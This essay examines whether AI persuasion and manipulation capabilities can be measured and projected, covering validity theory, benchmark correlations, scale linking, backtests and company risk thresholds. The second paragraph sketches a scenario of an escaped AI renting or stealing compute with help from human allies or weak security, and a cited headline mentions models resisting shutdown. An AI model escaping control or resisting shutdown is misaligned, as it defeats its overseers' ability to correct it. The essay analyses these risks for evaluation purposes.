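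Kapoor and colleagues' view is a stronger reply to forecasts of rapid benefits than to forecasts of rapid harm. A hospital can't use a new drug until regulators approve it, but someone can release a dangerous virus without approval. They don't conclude that AI is safe, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against its risks.

Slow adoption could even make one kind of attack easier. Karnofsky argues that if companies used human-level AI on only a few of the world's computers, a single AI that escaped would find plenty of computing power to rent or steal, and little competition for it. But it would still need human allies or weak computer security to get started, and factories before it could build its own robots or weapons. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe would protect people only if every practical route to a catastrophe included a step that AI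 couldn't speed up or avoid.

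## What measurement would justify projecting a trait

Some forecasts depend on a trait that keeps growing. In one, a rise from 60 to 70 on a persuasion test was taken as a sign that a chatbot scoring 200 could talk any guard into opening any door. Researchers can test each of the five premises behind such a forecast, and could find evidence against any of them.

### What the score measures

A test meant to measure persuasion might instead measure how much a model writes. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named trait. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that can't be observed directly. They proposed using a theory of the trait to make predictions, then checking whether the scores fit those predictions. If a test measures persuasion, models with high scores should also change more minds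 on new topics, and padding their messages with empty sentences shouldn't raise their scores. If either prediction fails, the test or the theory of persuasion is wrong.

Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test. The same score could be good evidence that a chatbot will sell shoes but poor evidence that it will get past a guard. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure of writing down every step from the score to the conclusion and testing the weakest ones. The five premises are a list of such steps.

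*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles from leading conferences to see how researchers establish the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. It calls for better practices and reporting standards and provides a checklist for benchmark designers. The checklist should improve new tests, but even a well-designed test covers only the range of its own tasks.

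### Several traits, several methods

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods. Suppose researchers score 50 AI models of similar age on persuasion and on skill at deception. They measure each trait in live conversations with people, and again by having another AI model rate the transcripts. The correlations below are invented, and each column shows a different possible result.

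| Measures compared | Two traits | One trait | Mostly method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: people and AI judge | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Deception: people and AI judge | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Persuasion and deception, both with people | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Persuasion and deception, both with AI judge | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Persuasion with people, deception with AI judge | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
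| Persuasion with AI judge, deception with people | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

In the "two traits" column, measures of the same trait agree well even when the methods differ, and persuasion scores are a poor guide to deception scores. The "one trait" column would support the premise that persuasion and deception are amounts of the same thing. In the last column, scores agree only when they come from the same method. A developer who used only the AI judge would see the 0.75 and might conclude that persuasion and deception were one ability, when both scores mostly reflected what the judge tends to rate highly.

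*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied a looser version of this design to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of them usable. It grouped the benchmarks under eleven concepts, none of them persuasion or deception. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often correlated poorly with one another, and some correlations were near or below zero.

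Sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect on agreement between benchmarks that sharing a concept had (0.275 against 0.138). When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks only by whether an AI judge scored them, sharing a concept no longer increased agreement.

They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

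These results held separately for models released before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that a single generation of models produced them. They don't settle whether reasoning and knowledge are one ability, because the analysis didn't control for the tendency of better models to do better at everything. Safety tests may also disagree only because a word like "bias" covers several things. But anyone who projects a "persuasion score" should first show that a second method ranks models in roughly the same order.

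The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of method. Kearns first found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance shared by 19 reasoning tasks. When Kearns took account of model size, that factor disappeared, and the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But that version also converted the scores to something like log-odds, and converting the scores without accounting for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The change of scale therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A claim that capability is a single trait should hold under such a change.

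Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of searching for an underlying trait. Generality here means how well a model does across many tasks and how its success declines as tasks get harder. They argue that assuming an "intelligence" behind this record adds nothing to it. This is sensible for comparing models on tasks they have already done, but a projection concerns tasks that nobody has tried yet, and it needs more than an average to connect them with the tasks on record.

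### Linking one range to the next

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same trait in the same way in every group or range compared. Without it, a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in the trait. For example, a word problem in English tests arithmetic in a fluent speaker, but it also tests English in someone still learning the language.

Schools that want to follow pupils on one scale for years can't use the same test throughout, because a test that suits ten-year-olds is too hard for most eight-year-olds. Instead, they give neighbouring grades different tests with some questions in common. If the average fourth-grader gets 31% of the shared questions right and the average fifth-grader gets 55%, then in the Rasch model the questions are 0.8 units above the fourth-grader's ability and 0.2 units below the fifth-grader's, so the fifth-grader is 1.0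 unit ahead. Test makers can then place all the other questions from both tests on the same scale.

The lead should be about one unit on every shared question. If it is 2.5 units on fractions, which the school teaches in fifth grade, and 0.2 on everything else, a single figure doesn't describe either change. Errors also build up over several grades. If each link is off by 0.1 units, eight links will typically be off by about 0.3 in total if the errors are random, and by 0.8 if they all go in the same direction.

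Ho and colleagues link AI benchmarks in much the same way, using models tested on several of them. The links are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes those benchmarks look harder than they are.

Linking people to a far superhuman machine would be harder still, because it requires tasks at which both sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If none of 100 experts can do a task, their true success rate could be anything from zero to about 3%. The task is then at least 3.5 units above the experts, but it could be 5 units above them or 50. Researchers could instead link the machine to a slightly weaker one, and so on down to a machine that overlaps with people. Each step assumes that the tasks still measure the same trait, and human results could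 not confirm this above the human level.

In persuasion, each audience is a task, and researchers can easily find hard ones because there will always be people whom no human persuader has convinced. Invariance is more doubtful. If persuasion were the same trait in people and machines, an AI's lead should be about equally large with every audience, but in the experiments with debaters and canvassers it was more than twice as large with hostile audiences as with friendly ones. To find out whether the limits of the 0-to-100 scale explain this difference, researchers would have to compare the leads on an unbounded scale.

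### Rating what tasks demand

Researchers can also build a scale without shared questions, by rating the tasks themselves. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or modelling other minds. Each runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and three example tasks for every level. The language model GPT-4o used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people (an average correlation of 0.86).

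A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, judged from questions where no other demand is higher. One version of Llama scored 4.3 for natural science and got 62% of the questions right. If the test had included many more of the hardest questions, its accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3. Ability scores also stay the same when other models are added to the comparison, whereas factor scores can change.

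Zhou and colleagues then predicted whether each of 15 models would answer a given question correctly. They report the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.84 for familiar kinds of task, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for benchmarks left out of the fitting. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped much further on new benchmarks. Describing what tasks have in common therefore helped to predict results on unseen ones, as it must if abilities hold across situations.

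The method is much weaker for projecting upwards. Even at level 5, the best models succeeded fairly often, and there were few questions that hard. To draw the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail every question, and gave it half of the total weight, so any estimated ability above 5 depends partly on that choice. The scales have no maximum, but numbers above 5 have little meaning until someone defines levels 6 and 7 and finds tasks for them. The questions were also all text with definite answers, so a persuasion scale would need its own levels, perhaps ranging from persuading a stranger with no opinion to persuading a guard with orders to refuse.

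### Predicting newer models from older ones

Backtesting means fitting a curve only to the models that existed at some past date and comparing its predictions with the models that came later. Ho and colleagues did this with a cutoff of September 2024. A straight line through the best models' capability scores slightly underestimated the following year's scores, probably because developers had begun to release reasoning models.

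Their forecast from late 2025 has since had a more serious test. It combines their growth rate of 0.55 units of capability a year with the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 2.65. Fifteen months later the best model should have scored about 3.35, which gives a horizon of about 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours. METR's results from November 2026 put recent models at about one working week. Both figures are rough, but this is good support for projecting time horizons a year ahead on tasks with checkable answers. It is much weaker support for projecting them ten years ahead, because a distant ceiling would have left the same record so far.

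Suppose that three generations of a chatbot shift opinions by 4, 7 and 9 points. A curve that levels off at 13 fits these figures exactly, and so does a logarithm that never stops rising:

levelling off: 13 − 9 × (2/3)^(n − 1)

open-ended: 9 + 6.08 × ln((n + 0.57) / 3.57)

| Generation (n) | Levelling off | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| 30 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

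If single conversations vary by 20 points, telling the two predictions apart would take about 55,000 conversations with the fourth generation, 7,000 with the fifth and 200 with the tenth, even if the measurements of the first three generations were exact. Predicting the next model correctly is therefore an easy test for a curve. A forecaster who wants to rule out a nearby ceiling should fit both a curve that levels off and one that doesn't, and publish how many generations must pass before measurements can distinguish them.

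Kearns ran a backtest over scores instead of dates. He hid one of the 19 tasks at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of the results on it, and predicted the best 20%. All three methods did worse above the range they had been fitted to:

| Method | Average error within the range | Average error above it |
|---|---|---|
| Size shapes abilities, abilities shape scores | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 0.91 | 1.47 |
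| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

The first method is Kearns's own, but its lead over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that lead comes from a single task. More importantly, predicting from size alone, already the worst method, lost the most accuracy outside the range of the data. A method's accuracy within that range is a poor guide to how large its errors will be beyond it.

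### How much room is left

Testing the headroom premise requires an estimate of the best possible performance, not just the best so far. For persuasion, one way to get this is to produce a very large number of messages and see whether the best message keeps improving as the pool grows. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2024 study, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 messages should be about 5.5 points better than average, the best of 1,000 about 11 points and the best of a million about 17.

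If the real gains stopped well short of these figures, that would be evidence of a ceiling for messages of this kind. If the gains matched them, people who expect a ceiling would have to place it higher. The hard part is finding the best message, since measuring the effect of just one to within two points takes about 400 readers. The result also wouldn't apply to conversations.

### Effects outside the laboratory

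An outcome function relates a system's level on a trait to its effect in the world. To estimate one, researchers would randomly assign weaker and stronger versions of a system to real users and record what the users do. If the stronger versions achieved no more, or each improvement achieved less than the last, that would be evidence against the premise that effects grow in proportion to the trait. A sudden jump in effect would also be evidence against it, but would offer little reassurance about risk.

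Such experiments can need enormous samples. Suppose that 1% of voters reply when a campaign's chatbot contacts them, and that one version changes the votes of 10% of those who reply and another changes the votes of 15%. The versions then change 0.10% and 0.15% of the votes of everyone contacted, and a researcher would need about eight million voters for each version to detect that difference in how people vote. It is more practical to measure the reply rate and the effect on those who reply separately, then multiply them. The product could be wrong if anything else differs between the laboratory and the field, so researchers should check it with at least one direct test.

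### What AI companies' thresholds assume

AI companies have had to decide how much persuasion is dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for. In an early version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". Grades like these rank every model on one scale, but they don't define how far apart the levels are.

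In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It planned to handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework again in August 2026.

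The framework's thresholds were still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It did so because Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model either can or can't do this, so the threshold doesn't require a scale of hacking ability. A threshold for persuasion could take the same form.

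Google DeepMind (2025) went in the opposite direction and added a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its description of the models covered, which are those that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines such a level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. A set of capabilities in named contexts needn't be a single quantity, so the definition doesn't assume a scalar.

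The procedure for applying a critical level comes closer to assuming a scale than the level itself does. Google DeepMind estimates how near a model is to the level, keeps a safety buffer below it, and may test more often if progress is fast enough to make the buffer inadequate. Estimating nearness only makes sense if distances between capability levels are meaningful, and setting the buffer requires a short projection of the progress expected before the next test. For biological and similar weapons, the framework also has a lower "tracked" level that would give some warning, but it has no such level for manipulation.

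Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation threshold as exploratory, and its manipulation research meets several of the requirements above. Researchers randomly assigned people to an AI explicitly told to steer them, an AI without that instruction, or a comparison without AI. They recorded behaviour as well as attitudes, and measured how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeds. Repeating the same design with successive models could supply data for a backtest.

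### Whether AI will soon persuade anyone of anything

The claim that AI will soon persuade anyone of anything needs all five premises in a strong form.

| Premise | What the claim needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity | The same skill changes opinions and actions | Across versions of an AI, the two effects were almost uncorrelated, though the samples were small |
| Holds across situations | Success with people who have reason to refuse | AI beat experts with volunteers, but nobody has tested it on people with orders to refuse |
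| Scale supports projection | A curve that has predicted later models | The 2024 curve for model size missed the gains from conversation and further training |
| Headroom | Near-certain success with everyone | The best combination of methods tried by 2025 had an estimated effect of 26.5 points on opponents |
| Proportionate effect | Influence that lasts and works outside experiments | An effect of 12.9 points fell to 1.9 within months, and about 1% of people replied to campaign texts |

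The failed forecast in the third row underestimated AI, so it doesn't show that persuasion is about to level off. But nobody has yet measured successive models with the same method for long enough to say how quickly persuasion is improving, so there is little evidence to support the word "soon".

"Anyone" is even harder to support, because average effects don't measure how many people can't be persuaded at all. If an AI persuaded all 300 people in a random sample, researchers could be fairly confident that it would fail with fewer than 1% of people, but 1% of the world's population is about 80 million. "Anything" would also have to include claims people can check for themselves, such as how many fingers they have.

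A forecaster could make a weaker claim that still matters and that an experiment could refute. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2028, an AI will persuade at least half of a random sample of security guards to break a rule during an exercise, after their employer has warned them that someone will try. Researchers could run the exercise every year, starting now, with experienced human persuaders and the same old AI model taking part each time. If the guards became more suspicious, the old model would succeed less often, and researchers could allow for that when judging newer models.
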